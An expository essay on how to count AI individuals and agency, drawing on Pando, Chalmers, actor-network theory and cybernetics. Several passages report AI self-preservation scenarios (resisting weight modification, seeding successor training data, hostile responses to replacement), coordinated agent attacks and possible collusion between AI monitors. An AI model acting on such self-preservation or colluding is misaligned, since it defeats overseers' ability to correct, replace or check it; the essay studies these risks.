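Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* uses plants to illustrate the difficulty. Pando is a grove of around 47,000 genetically identical quaking aspens in Utah. Each tree seems to be an individual, since the others stay up if someone cuts it down. But they all grow from one root system, and by some estimates the whole grove, at 6,600 tons, is the largest single organism on Earth. A cutting planted in another state would have Pando's genes but grow on separate roots, and a branch from an unrelated aspen could be grafted onto one of Pando's trunks and live off its roots despite having different genes.

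Unlike AI systems, people are easy to talk about as individuals because the different ways of counting them agree. Kulveit remarks that when we read that Reinhold Messner climbed Everest, we do not ask whether his body, his mind or his motivation reached the summit, because they went up together.

Pando shows that these ways of counting can disagree, and that learning more biology doesn't necessarily settle the matter. Botanists know how the roots and genes are arranged, yet two answers are still defensible. As with reference frames, the better one depends on the purpose. A logger wants to know the number of trunks, while someone worried about a disease to which the trees' shared genes make them vulnerable should treat the grove as one.

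Pando does not prove that AI systems resemble aspens. Kulveit expects some intuitions to carry over from people and some from plants, and thinks other features of AI systems are stranger than either. Unlike Pando's trunks, which always share their roots, the accountant's conversation normally has no live link to a stranger's conversation with the same model. In this respect the two conversations are more like cuttings planted in separate gardens, because what she types does not reach the stranger unless the company uses it to train a later version.

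### Six candidates

*The Artificial Self* (Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues, 2026) lists six things a person might be dealing with when they use an AI system. The weights are the model's internal numerical values, which the company stores as a file. An instance is one conversation, including everything said in it so far and the model running it. The collective is all the instances of the same weights running at a given moment. A lineage is a succession of related models, such as the versions of Anthropic's Claude, that keep something of the same persona. The character is the persona itself, a pattern of behaviour that is brought out by prompts and training and is not necessarily tied to one set of weights. The scaffolded system is the model together with its tools, instructions and memory stores.

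As long as nothing changes, the accountant has no reason to tell these apart. The table shows what happens to each under three changes that could have happened during her six weeks.

| Candidate | She opens a new conversation | The company puts a successor model into her old conversation | The company instructs the model to be brisk and sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Same | Different | Same |
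| Instance | Different | Different | Same |
| Collective | Same | Different | Same |
| Lineage | Same | Same | Same |
| Character | Same | Same, if training preserved it | Different |
| Scaffolded system | Same | Partly different | Partly different |

The weights and the collective have identical rows, but if the company stopped running the model and kept the file, only the weights would survive. Whether she had one assistant or several over the six weeks therefore depends on which candidate we count as the assistant, much as other judgements about agency depend on the analyst's frame.

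The choice of where to draw the boundary also affects predictions about what AI systems will do. A central argument in work on AI risk is that systems that pursue goals will tend to preserve themselves. Douglas and colleagues point out that how a system would do this depends on what it takes itself to be. A system that took itself to be its weights might try to stop engineers from modifying or deleting them. One that took itself to be a character would have less reason to resist deletion, but it might try to get its conversations into the next model's training data. A collective might sacrifice some of its instances to preserve the whole. Researchers have provoked hostile behaviour in simulated settings by telling a model that a newer one will replace its weights. Douglas and colleagues suggest that for a model that identified with its lineage, replacement would be closer to growing older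 than to dying.

Their experiments partly support this. They found that telling a model to adopt a different coherent boundary can change its behaviour as much as giving it different goals. Models generally preferred coherent identities, though different models leaned towards different ones. In another experiment, a model's description of its own nature changed with the assumptions of whoever was talking to it, and the team reports that expectations about identity can affect a model even through conversation on seemingly unrelated subjects.

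If changing a model's idea of its own boundary affects its behaviour as much as changing its goal, an experimenter who gives a model a goal and records whether it resists replacement is also testing an unstated assumption about what would be replaced. But that comparison depends on which goals the experimenters chose, since a small change of goal may hardly affect behaviour. They also changed the boundary by instruction, and language models follow instructions to play all sorts of parts, so the experiments don't show that any of the six boundaries is the correct one. They do support the claim that a self-description affects behaviour, which is enough to make it matter for safety.

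Some consequences of the boundary between AI systems do not depend on how a model conceives of itself. A person who resists manipulation will remember the attempt, but a user of most chat assistants can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try other words on a copy that has no record of the refusal. Douglas and colleagues conclude that an AI system with exactly a human's goals would still do better to rely on fixed policies and give away less in each exchange.

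The same feature could have affected the accountant's decision. If a reply advised her to wait, she could have gone back and asked again until one encouraged her to resign. She would then have been choosing her advice. When she later reread the conversation to find out whether the wish to resign was her own, it might have shown only the reply she kept.

### What the accountant was talking to

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, a Simons Foundation seminar abstract, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that users talk to virtual entities tied to threads of conversation, not to abstract models or pieces of hardware. He calls these entities quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

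*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains Chalmers's reasoning. He is looking for a single unified system that actually processes what the user types, produces the replies, and lasts through the conversation. Its apparent beliefs and desires should be coherent, and the ones a theorist attributes to it should match them. The abstract model fits these criteria poorly because it is a mathematical function that does not change during a conversation and behaves very differently with different users. Hardware also fits poorly, because one reply may come from a server in New York and the next from one in Texas, while each server handles many conversations at once.

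A virtual instance, the model as it runs on one conversation wherever the computing takes place, avoids these problems. But a company may send some of a user's questions in a conversation to a standard model and others to a reasoning model, and the conversation would then contain several virtual instances. Chalmers therefore settles on the thread, a series of virtual instances, each continuing the conversation from the one before.

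*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* recounts Chalmers's argument that an AI system can be a real thing even if it is spread across many machines. He compares it to an Amazon shopping cart. Machines around the world implement the cart, but customers can put things in it and find them there later, and people still consider it real.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch concludes that the companion on the other side of the screen is an illusion. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) quotes his point that ten exchanges might go through ten different data centres, with only a textual record to connect them. Similarly, when a doctor leaves and a successor takes over the clinical notes, the patient has a new doctor. Keeling and Street reply that two running copies of one model are duplicates with the same dispositions, so the better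 comparison is a successor with all of the first doctor's memories and habits. They admit that this reply does not help when the company switches to a different model partway through a conversation.

Beckmann and Butlin argue that Birch is also wrong about the textual record. As a language model processes each token, it stores intermediate results that it uses to compute later tokens. In one study, Claude had to write a line that rhymed with one ending in "grab it". A representation of "rabbit" became active before the model wrote any of the new line, and it then shaped the words leading up to the rhyme. If a different model took over after the first two words, it would receive the text without the stored results. It would have to compute its own and might end the line with "habit" instead. The same model on another server would recompute nearly identical results.

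Beckmann and Butlin infer that a conversation involves the same mind after a change of server but a new one after a change of model, if there are minds here at all. They therefore prefer to identify the AI interlocutor with the virtual instance, whereas Chalmers identifies it with the thread. Suppose an accountant confided in a chatbot for several weeks, and the company replaced the model in week four. If she stayed in the same conversation, she had two interlocutors on Beckmann and Butlin's view and one on Chalmers's. If she opened a new conversation most evenings, she may have confided in about thirty, unless a memory feature carried over enough for a defender of threads to count them as one.

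*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a critical response, treats the question of where the interlocutor physically is as interesting but unproductive. That seems right for most of the accountant's purposes. She needs to know whether the assistant remembers what she told it about her savings, and she can find out by asking it. The question matters more when someone claims that the assistant was loyal to her, or deceived her over several weeks, because both claims require something that existed throughout that time.

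Keeling and Street think a character arises between a language model and its user as each predicts the other, not inside the model, where Birch looks for it. They compare this with a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Knowing that the queen is ruthless helps to predict the game, but nobody needs to credit her with a mind, because Roberta's and Callum's minds explain what happens more simply.

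Keeling and Street argue that no simpler explanation works for a language model, since tracing the computations is hopeless and the character's apparent beliefs and desires give the best predictions. On a view like Dennett's, that is enough for the character to have them. Keeling and Street present this as a plausible case and leave open whether Dennett is right. If he is, the accountant helped to produce the acquaintance she was confiding in, and a boundary around the software would leave out part of that acquaintance.

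### Recognizing a character

People who use Claude a lot sometimes read an unfamiliar passage and judge that it is "so Claude". Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, starts from a LinkedIn post made up of phrases the model often uses, such as "load-bearing" and "one honest caveat". Loi argues that recognizing this manner does not identify any particular model, conversation or mind. Similarly, a listener may correctly recognize David Gilmour's style in an unfamiliar guitar solo even if another guitarist is playing.

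Loi argues that if people agree on "so Claude" judgements without knowing where a text came from, and if those judgements hold up when stock phrases are removed and extend to new kinds of task, the best explanation may be that the responses share a real disposition. Loi has not run these tests, and concedes that many such judgements, perhaps most, come from a brand stereotype.

Some independent evidence suggests that a model represents its characters in a structured way. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study by Lu and colleagues, who prompted three open models to play 275 roles and recorded their internal activity. It took only 4 dimensions to capture 70 per cent of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. In all three models, the most important dimension ran from roles close to the ordinary assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to ghosts and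 demons.

Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation in which the model had gradually come to claim that it was conscious. They left the text unchanged but shifted the stored results from the model's earlier replies by about 15 per cent towards the ordinary assistant. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time and the edited one called itself a language model every time. On twelve further questions, the edit lowered the model's score from 5.5 to 2.1, on a scale from 0 for the ordinary assistant to 9 for the self-described conscious being. Another language model did the scoring, and they tested only one model on one conversation, so this is weak support for any general claim. The result suggests that a persona can persist through something other than the text of the conversation.

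Two other candidates for an individual AI mind are based on personas. One is a stretch of a conversation during which a single persona is active, so if the persona changed, the conversation would contain two minds in succession. The other is the machinery in a model that produces a given persona wherever it appears, so everyone who brings out the same persona in the same model would be talking to the same mind. Both candidates require personas to have fairly clear boundaries, and the evidence for that is still thin. Proponents also have to explain why a change of persona is not just a change of personality. Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker, was still the same person after an iron rod went through his brain and altered his character.

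Loi does not choose among these candidates, but argues that a character is separable from its bearer. The same character can appear immediately in a new conversation, in another model or in a human parodist's imitation, and a conversation can continue after its character disappears. When OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o, users protested at losing a warmth they had grown used to, and the company restored access. Lai's study of 1,482 public posts about the episode found substantial evidence of attachment, beyond annoyance at losing a useful tool. Loi calls the episode far from decisive, but it fits the idea that people become attached to a character, regardless of what runs it.

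If the model in the accountant's conversation had changed in week four but kept the same manner, she would probably have gone on trusting it. Her trust would have rested on three weeks of replies from a different model, and the company might have trained the new one towards different goals. A change of manner alone might have made her wary, even though nothing else had changed. Recognizing a character is therefore a poor way to check whether the system giving advice is the one that earned a person's trust.

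### How the unit changes the size of a threat

Suppose that the accountant came out of her six weeks with one changed view, say that loyalty to an employer is foolish. Someone who takes her instance as the agent will see an adult who discussed her job and changed her mind, which happens all the time. But OpenAI put its weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. If a language model with that many users changed one view in 0.1 per cent of them, a purely hypothetical rate, it would affect

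1,200,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,200,000 people.

Each instance would look harmless. If the model changed the view of one user in 1,000, a reviewer who followed 1,000 randomly chosen users would have about a 37 per cent chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of finding nobody whose view it had changed. Finding one would not help much, because people also change their minds for other reasons. If 2 per cent of people would have changed this view anyway (both rates are invented), the model would raise the rate to 2.1 per cent. An experiment would need roughly 315,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level.

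The effect of persuasion on public opinion depends on its direction as well as on how many people it reaches. If 1.2 million friends each persuaded one person, independently and with even odds of arguing for or against a proposal, the changes would nearly cancel out, typically leaving a surplus of only about 1,100 people on one side (the square root of 1.2 million). A model with a consistent slant that persuaded as many people would move all 1.2 million the same way. Real friends are less independent, since many of them read the same news, so the actual contrast would be smaller. Still, many copies of one adviser can shift public opinion in a way that the same number of separate advisers usually cannot.

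An analyst can use the individual model at either scale. One who treats the instance as the agent will find 1.2 million small influences, each of which might pass any reasonable test of honest advice, while one who treats the weights or the collective as the agent will find a single large influence by comparing whole populations of users. The larger unit also suggests a different remedy, in which the company corrects the slant for everybody by changing the weights. A warning in each chat would rely on every user noticing something that is almost undetectable from inside one conversation.

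Choosing the larger unit can lead people to mistake one large influence for one large intention. Kulveit warns that people who assume AI systems have human-like individuality tend to overestimate how coherent and goal-directed those systems are. An imbalance in the training text could produce the 1.2 million changed views without any aim, much as the video service's ranker could shift its users' taste without having that as a goal.

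Kulveit also warns of the opposite mistake, which is to overlook cooperation between systems because we count them as separate. He suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. It is hard to make them really fight, because one brain controls both hands and knows too much about what each will do. Some AI safety proposals set AI systems against one another so that each keeps the others in check, and these may fail in a similar way if the systems share most of their training. The systems might act alike without communicating, because each expects the others to behave as it does.

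AI systems can also communicate directly. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 of them had joined one attack. Counting them as 1,200 separate agents leaves out the messages, while counting them as one collective agent doesn't explain why about 500 of them did not join the attack. Researchers would have to study both the agents and their messages to explain who joined.

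## Agency as something produced by networks and social attribution

Many social scientists think that examining a person or a machine alone cannot reveal agency, much as examining each software agent separately could not explain the attack in METR's report. They give two reasons for this, which people often confuse.

Some say that agency is an effect of relations among people and things. When an accountant uses a language model to write her letter of resignation, she, the model, the company that trained it and the strangers who had written about leaving their jobs all help to produce the letter, whether or not anybody notices. Others say that agency is a status that people confer, much as a firm authorizes some employees to sign contracts. On this view, the model is an agent if people treat it as something that acts and can answer for its actions.

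Having an effect and being treated as an agent don't always go together. If an accountant's phone suggests a few words as she types a letter, the software affects the letter, but hardly anyone would treat it as an agent. A gambler who thanks a lucky coin treats the coin as an agent, although it had no effect on the dice.

### Latour's door

The best-known theory of the first kind is actor-network theory, which the French sociologist Bruno Latour developed with Michel Callon and John Law. *Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) summarizes the theory's definition of an actor as whatever makes a difference. *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (Latour, 1992) suggests finding out what difference a thing makes by imagining what people or other things would have to do without it.

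His main example is a door in Paris where, one freezing February day, somebody posted a notice that the automatic door closer was on strike. A building needs openings, but an open hole in the wall lets in cold, noise and rats. A hinged door lets people go through with a push instead of knocking down part of the wall and rebuilding it each time.

In Latour's example, visitors to a building forget to shut the door. The building's managers could try to train hundreds of visitors, or they could hire a porter and train only one person. But a porter costs money, finds the job dull, and may fall asleep after two months of perfect service. A strong spring is more reliable, but it slams the door. Regular users learn to keep their distance from the person in front, while strangers get bloody noses. The spring replaces the trained porter but requires more skill from visitors. Latour calls the behaviour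 that a device imposes on its users prescription.

A hydraulic piston removes most of this difficulty. It takes energy from each person who opens the door and releases it slowly to close the door, so everyone who enters does a little of the porter's work without meaning to. At each stage, the work and the discipline move between people and things. Someone who studied only the people could not explain why the building stays warm.

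Latour also applies the idea to his own conduct. His car sounds an alarm until he fastens his seat belt, and one morning, in a bad mood, he tries to ignore it and gives in after twenty seconds. He imagines a stricter car that will not start until a sensor detects the fastened belt. He has his mechanics unlink the sensor from the ignition, and engineers respond with a belt that straps the driver in when the door closes. He asks whether the morality is in him or in the car, and answers that he, the car, the engineers and the police together make him behave well.

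This suggests that outside control does not always reduce autonomy. The alarm keeps Latour from doing what he wants that morning, but it enforces a law that he says he freely accepted when he got his licence. On Christman's test he might well endorse the result, since he knows what the alarm is for and can hear it working. The accountant, by contrast, does not know which kinds of reply the company's training favoured, and she gets no signal when one of them influences her.

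Some writers apply this definition to software. Susanne Krasmann argues that algorithms can have agency because agency means making a difference and requires no consciousness or motives. The video service's ranker, which fails the causal test, is an actor in this sense because users' tastes would have developed differently without it. Kropp and Renner's *Automation, Co-Agency and Responsibility* discusses therapy robots, which can act only because people deploy and maintain them. The people's work in turn depends on the robots and the surrounding infrastructure.

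### Barad and Verbeek

In Latour's story, the porter and the hinge seem to exist before anybody brings them together. Karen Barad, a physicist and feminist theorist, makes the stronger claim in the 2003 essay *Posthumanist Performativity* that relations come before the things they relate.

The argument starts from Niels Bohr's interpretation of quantum physics. An experimenter can give "position" a definite meaning only with an apparatus that has fixed parts, such as a ruler nailed to a table, whereas "momentum" requires movable parts, so no single arrangement can define both. Similarly, light that passes through two slits forms a pattern typical of waves, but the pattern disappears if experimenters alter the apparatus to detect which slit each photon goes through. Bohr resolved the apparent contradiction by taking each result to describe light together with a particular apparatus, rather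 than light by itself.

Barad concludes that the basic units of the world are such combinations, which the essay calls phenomena. Barad writes "intra-action" because "interaction" suggests that two separate things met. A particular arrangement makes what Barad calls an agential cut, a division within the phenomenon between what is measured and what measures it. On this view agency happens in the intra-action and, in a line that Emilia Ruvalcaba de la Garza quotes, "is not an attribute". Barad does not deny that individuals exist. In the interview *Intra-actions*, Barad says they "do not not exist" but are not individually determinate.

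Abel and colleagues also borrowed an example from Bohr, but they treat the boundary as a commitment made by the analyst. For Barad, the physical arrangement determines the boundary, so an analyst who wanted a different boundary would have to change the arrangement.

The claim is hard to accept in full when applied to people. The accountant had savings, a husband and an old idea of teaching before the conversation began, so these did not depend on it. Barad insists that the argument is not an analogy from physics, and that nothing justifies limiting Bohr's insight to laboratories. But someone can accept Bohr's account of light and still think that people have most of their characteristics regardless of whom they are talking to.

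A narrower version is more plausible. Before the six weeks, the accountant may have had only a vague unhappiness, which became a definite wish to resign as she and the assistant put it into words. In that case, she had no earlier, settled wish that the assistant could have distorted, and the question of whether it changed what she wanted would have no clear answer. She could still ask whether she would reject the wish if she learned how it had formed.

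The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek takes a more practical approach, usually known as technological mediation. He argues that technologies help shape how people perceive the world and act in it, and so help shape the people too. One of his examples is the pregnancy ultrasound. The image shows the fetus as if it were separate from the woman carrying it, and measurements taken from the image can indicate a raised risk of Down's syndrome. The fetus becomes a possible patient, and the parents have a decision to make. Even parents who decline the scan have made a decision that their grandparents never faced.

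The scan changes what the parents are responsible for without recommending anything. The accountant's assistant could have had a similar effect without giving any bad advice. Once it offered to draft a letter, she could resign that evening, and once it described her mood as burnout, a quarrel at work became a question about her health. Verbeek doesn't think people could be free of all such influence, and he locates freedom in how they deal with the technologies that shape them. On this view, the accountant could exercise her freedom by asking the assistant for the best case for staying, or by talking to her husband before she opened the program.

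### Agency as a licence

The second family of theories starts from how people treat one another. Chai and Railton describe agency as a capacity of AI systems, while Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski (2024), in *The Matrix of AI Agency*, describe it as a social status, "a socially granted license to issue actions". People acquire this licence through social life, and others monitor how they use it. The paper classifies entities by the abilities that people attribute to them and by their relative power in social networks.

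The accountant allowed her AI assistant to draft for her but not to resign for her. Her employer would have ignored a letter the software sent on its own initiative, however well written. Anicker and colleagues write that "not all entities can grant agency", and the accountant's private view of the assistant would not have bound the firm.

People also disagree about who or what should count as an agent. Timaite and Castelle cite an experiment by Anicker and Flaßhoff in which some participants described ChatGPT as having the qualities of an agent after talking to it, and others did not. Languages also differ in how they express agency. In languages with ergative case, the word for "boy" is marked differently in "the boy threw a rock" than in "the boy fell over". Alessandro Duranti, who studied Samoan, found clues in its grammar to whom speakers regard as an agent. English speakers can leave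 the agent out altogether, as in "mistakes were made".

The licence matters for human autonomy because people can lose it to a machine. Suppose the accountant's husband tells her that the chatbot decided she should resign. He is treating the software as an agent and no longer treating her as the author of her own decision. She might do this to herself, too, if the new career went badly and she wanted somebody else to have chosen it.

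Dahlin's *And say the AI responded?* reports ethnographic fieldwork in which people coordinated their perceptions of an AI system's autonomy with one another, sometimes ascribing autonomous features to the system and sometimes denying that it had them. She concludes that how people and AI engage with each other in practice shapes their relations more than the official division of tasks does. If this is typical, a survey that asks people once whether a system is an agent will record only the answer that suited the moment. The accountant might have felt in the evening that the assistant understood her, and told a worried colleague the next morning that it was only a program. Dahlin would rather ask what it means to be in such relations than who has agency.

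Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber, writing about autonomous weapons in 2016, draw on both families. They treat autonomy as an effect of "discourses and material practices" that join humans and machines or mark the differences between them, rather than as a capacity intrinsic to an entity. A weapon that selects its own target looks autonomous if one considers only the moment of firing, but people had already decided what sort of object counts as a target, chosen the area and approved the mission. They stress the need to state how humans and machines differ, and do not infer that the two are much the same.

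If autonomy depends on material practices as well as on how people talk, a ministry cannot restore human control just by declaring that an officer is in charge. It would have to change those practices, for example by giving the officer enough time and information to refuse a strike.

### Six definitions and a motive

Timaite and Castelle argue that AI researchers have long left the social side of agency out of their definitions. They searched Google Scholar for terms such as "language agent", read the most cited works, and followed citations back to earlier definitions and forward to later uses. They chose a small number of definitions as exemplary and compared six from 1993 to 1997 on a grid adapted from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who describe agency in terms of flexibility (the first three features below) and accountability (the last three).

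| Feature | Meaning | Definitions that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Determining whether some behaviour occurs | 6 of 6 |
| Composition | Designing one's behaviour to accomplish something | 6 of 6 |
| Anticipation | Foreseeing how others will react | 1 of 6 |
| Evaluation | Receiving praise or blame, and giving reasons on demand | 0 of 6 |
| Entitlement | Having a right to behave in a certain way | 0 of 6 |
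| Obligation | Having a duty to behave in a certain way | 1 of 6 |

Only Cristiano Castelfranchi, who worked on systems of several interacting agents, includes anticipation and obligation in his definition. He thought an agent that benefits from another's action may owe a favour in return. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition, by contrast, covers anything that "can be viewed as" perceiving its environment and acting on it, which would include a thermostat.

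Because Timaite and Castelle chose the six as ideal types, the table does not show how common such definitions were. The grid also determines part of the result in advance, because Enfield and Kockelman consider accountability essential to agency, so a definition that omits it will look deficient. An engineer in 1995 who wanted a robot to cross a room had little reason to mention duties. The omission matters more when companies give software access to people's calendars and code, because someone must then be accountable for what the software does.

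Companies and researchers now describe AI systems as having "increasing agency", and a 2023 OpenAI white paper presents "agenticness" as a potentially helpful property. Timaite and Castelle consider such language incoherent and suggest that it suits some firms. If the public comes to believe that a model acts by itself, people may blame the model for the harm it causes instead of the firm that built it.

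The charge of incoherence goes too far. Dung claims that one system can start its own behaviour more often than another, or plan further ahead. Researchers can test that claim, and it does not depend on whether anybody holds the system accountable. Such measures are still meaningful even though, as Timaite and Castelle have shown, they leave something out.

The claim about blame rests on firms' incentives, and Timaite and Castelle offer no evidence that any firm has escaped blame this way. They themselves cite an experiment by Stuart and Kneer (2021), which found that when a robot harms someone, people tend to look for another human to hold accountable. Firms can also shift blame by denying that their software is an agent. If the accountant complained, the company could reply that its product is merely a tool and that she wrote the letter. An experimenter could compare the two descriptions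 by giving groups the same story of harm, calling the software an agent in one version and a tool in the other, and asking how much the company is to blame.

Timaite and Castelle end by asking people who use AI agents whether they would praise or blame one for its work, trust its explanation of what it did, or give it a gift and expect something in return. They expect at least some of these questions to sound absurd, and take that as a sign that the licence has not been granted in practice. Blame seems pointless, for example, if a system cannot learn from it. This reason weakens when a product can store a user's complaint and adjust its later replies, though that is still far from being obliged to return a gift.

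### Markets, bureaucracies and language models

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that large models are a new way for people to use information that other people have accumulated. They therefore group these models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and consider it a mistake to see them primarily as intelligent agents.

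In a market, no one knows every farmer's harvest and every baker's plans, but the price of wheat summarizes much of that knowledge, and a baker can act on it without meeting a farmer. A bureaucracy similarly sorts millions of citizens into categories that officials can handle. Both kinds of summary are useful but leave things out. A language model likewise condenses an enormous quantity of human writing into a form that people can consult. The accountant was drawing on what thousands of strangers had written about leaving their jobs, and nobody needed to intend the particular mixture she received.

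She should therefore ask whose experience went into the summary and what it omitted, rather than whether an agent was honest with her. People who resigned and quickly regretted it may have written less about it than those who flourished, which might make resignation sound safer than it is. *Reassembling Agency*, an actor-network study of AI in scientific work, similarly finds continuity with older practices, describing AI as organizing the space for judgement differently but on foundations that go back to the beginnings of social statistics.

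A social technology can also be an agent. A firm is an institution through which people pool what they know, and a firm that sets its prices to maximize profit passes the causal test. So does software that someone builds around a language model and directs to pursue a goal. The market comparison suits the accountant's chat assistant well, but it would be less useful for understanding a program that applied to training courses on her behalf and tried another route after each rejection, because no market does that for an individual customer.

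### A person and a door closer

Critics of Latour object that if everything that makes a difference acts, a person and a door closer differ only in what they contribute. The anthropologist Alf Hornborg accepts that objects constrain and prompt what living things do, but he insists on the difference between "purposive agency and merely having consequences" and attributes agency only to living things. Andreas Malm attributes it only to beings with minds. He points out that a meteorite makes a difference but has only causal impact. Both have political reasons for these limits. They fear that attributing agency to everything will obscure who exploits whom, and Malm thinks that only deliberate human action can halt climate change.

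Crowley (2022), in *Accidental Agents*, thinks these accusations are mostly ill-founded. The political theorists Jane Bennett and William Connolly, whom critics often attack along with Latour, do distinguish people from things. Connolly reserves "complex agency" for humans, and Bennett says she cannot imagine a society that would not put human health and survival first. Crowley objects to deciding in advance which abilities each type of being has. He asks what each participant contributed to a particular action, and argues that this requires finer distinctions than a division between humans and everything else.

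The causal test can provide one such distinction. Suppose the managers of Latour's building want the door to stay open on summer afternoons. A porter who hears this will stop shutting it, while the hydraulic closer will keep shutting it until someone props it open or removes the mechanism. Both are actors in Latour's sense, because the building would be colder in winter without them, but only the porter adjusts to a change in what the action achieves. Latour's definition and the causal test address different questions, so we can use both.

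Hornborg's line and the causal test can classify an AI system differently. The planner in the video service is inanimate, so Hornborg would group it with the door closer, but it passes the causal test, as the porter does. A company that relied only on Hornborg's line would have no reason to treat the planner differently from the ranker.

Crowley objects that Latour's theory leaves little room for political conflict. Latour said he wanted to understand how some groups come to dominate others, but Crowley reads his later politics as negotiation. The accountant, for example, wanted to settle the question of her job, while the company may have profited from every further evening she spent on it. A description that lists her, the model and the company as participants in one network could be accurate and still omit that their interests conflicted. Crowley keeps agency distributed but allows that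 groups of people and things can oppose each other. The accountant might enlist her husband, a friend who teaches and a second AI system asked to criticize the first one's advice.

### Can an attribution be mistaken?

Theories in the second family face a different objection. If being an agent consists in having others treat you as one, then nobody who treats something as an agent can be wrong. Timaite and Castelle come close to accepting this when they discuss researchers who test language models for deception. In some of these experiments, the prompt tells the model that it wants something it can get only by deceiving somebody. Timaite and Castelle argue that the experimenters thereby assume an agent from the start. They conclude that the models are indeed agents, "but only for these researchers".

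One reply is that a status can depend on people in general without depending on each person's opinion. Money is worth something only because people accept it, yet someone who accepts a forged banknote has made a mistake. Similarly, the gambler's gratitude does not make the coin an agent, because nobody else holds it to account. Timaite and Castelle expect AI agency to become coherent only when people consistently ascribe accountability to AI systems or the law enforces that accountability.

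Licences can also turn out to be undeserved. Timaite and Castelle mention that California has both granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars to operate. Revoking permission makes sense only if the authorities can learn something about the cars, such as how they behave in traffic. Just as a person can hold a valid driving licence without being able to drive, an AI system could have the status of an agent without the abilities that status presupposes. But anyone who gives this reply accepts that some facts about a system do not depend on attribution. The ranker would still fail the causal test even if everyone in the video company called it an agent.

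Their criticism of the deception experiments also depends on such facts. It is a good criticism because a model's deceiving on instruction is little evidence of whether it would deceive without one. Researchers can check this by removing the instruction, but they would have nothing to check if agency were only something people ascribe to the model.

The objection is more serious when applied to people. Under the old common-law doctrine of coverture, a married woman in England generally could not own property or make contracts in her own name. If agency were purely a licence, these women would not have been agents in such matters, because the people and courts around them had refused to grant it. Reformers argued that the women were capable of running their own affairs and that the law was wrong to deny it. We need an account of human autonomy that supports their claim. Such an account can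 still accept the second family's point that the refusal did real damage, since a wife who could not make contracts had fewer chances to exercise her judgement.

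## AI in systems theory: feedback, self-maintenance and communication

If an account of agency needs facts that do not depend on attribution, a system's organization, meaning how its parts affect one another and its surroundings, may provide them. Systems theorists have studied this in machines, animals and societies since the 1940s. Their work supports both the individual and the distributed model of AI agency. One branch provides a strict test of what makes something an individual, while theorists in other branches find purposes in circuits that run through several people and machines.

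### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the present state and an intended one. Steam-engine governors and thermostats already used negative feedback, in which a device responds to its current error by reducing it. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth extended the idea to animals and people.

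Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, consider only the inputs and outputs of an object that an observer has separated from its surroundings. Its behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, which a thrown stone does not. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at some final condition. They argue that not all machines are purposeful in this sense. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its movement is not directed at any final condition. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful because signals from the target keep correcting its course.

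Their case for treating machines and animals alike rests partly on the similar ways feedback fails in both. A machine that tracks a moving light may overshoot, correct too hard and swing further each time until it misses the light altogether. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, have a similar problem when they lift a glass of water to drink. The hand swings more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

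The 1943 standard is easier to meet than Kenton and colleagues' causal test because it only requires a system to respond to its own error, which a thermostat does.

A feedback circuit can also run through more than one body or machine. Suppose the accountant enters a spending plan, the assistant reports how far it exceeds her income, she cuts something, and they repeat this until the plan balances. The shortfall guides her changes to the plan much as the target guides the torpedo, but this circuit includes both her and the assistant.

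Her conversations about the quarrel might have formed a different kind of circuit. If each reply agreed with her a little more strongly than she felt, and this raised her conviction by 10 percent every evening, a conviction of 2 on a scale of 10 would pass 10 on the seventeenth evening. This is positive feedback, which adds to a signal without correcting it. Under the 1943 definition, the circuit would have no goal, even though it moved her steadily in one direction.

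### Systems that make their own boundary

Rosenblueth and colleagues needed an observer to separate an object from its surroundings before they could study it, whereas the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela argued that living things separate themselves. They introduced the term "autopoiesis", or self-production, in 1972. Their *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980) defines an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produces its own components, which keep regenerating the network and make it a distinct unit in the space where they exist. A living cell, for example, makes the fats and proteins of its membrane, and the membrane holds the cell's chemicals close enough together to keep reacting.

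A car is not autopoietic, because other processes make its parts. Maturana and Varela call such machines allopoietic, meaning that they produce something other than themselves. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (2026) gives the example of a car factory, which produces cars, not factories.

An autopoietic system specifies its own boundary by producing itself, whereas an observer has to draw the boundary of an allopoietic machine by deciding what counts as its input and output. This limits Abel and colleagues' claim that every judgement about agency depends on the analyst's frame. A rabbit's body repairs its skin and not its hutch, even if an analyst has reasons to treat the rabbit and hutch as one system. Maturana and Varela would accept that the accountant and the assistant formed a larger machine, since they hold that a feedback loop through the environment belongs to a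 machine that includes that environment. But the larger machine would not be an individual, because the conversation did not produce the accountant or the assistant.

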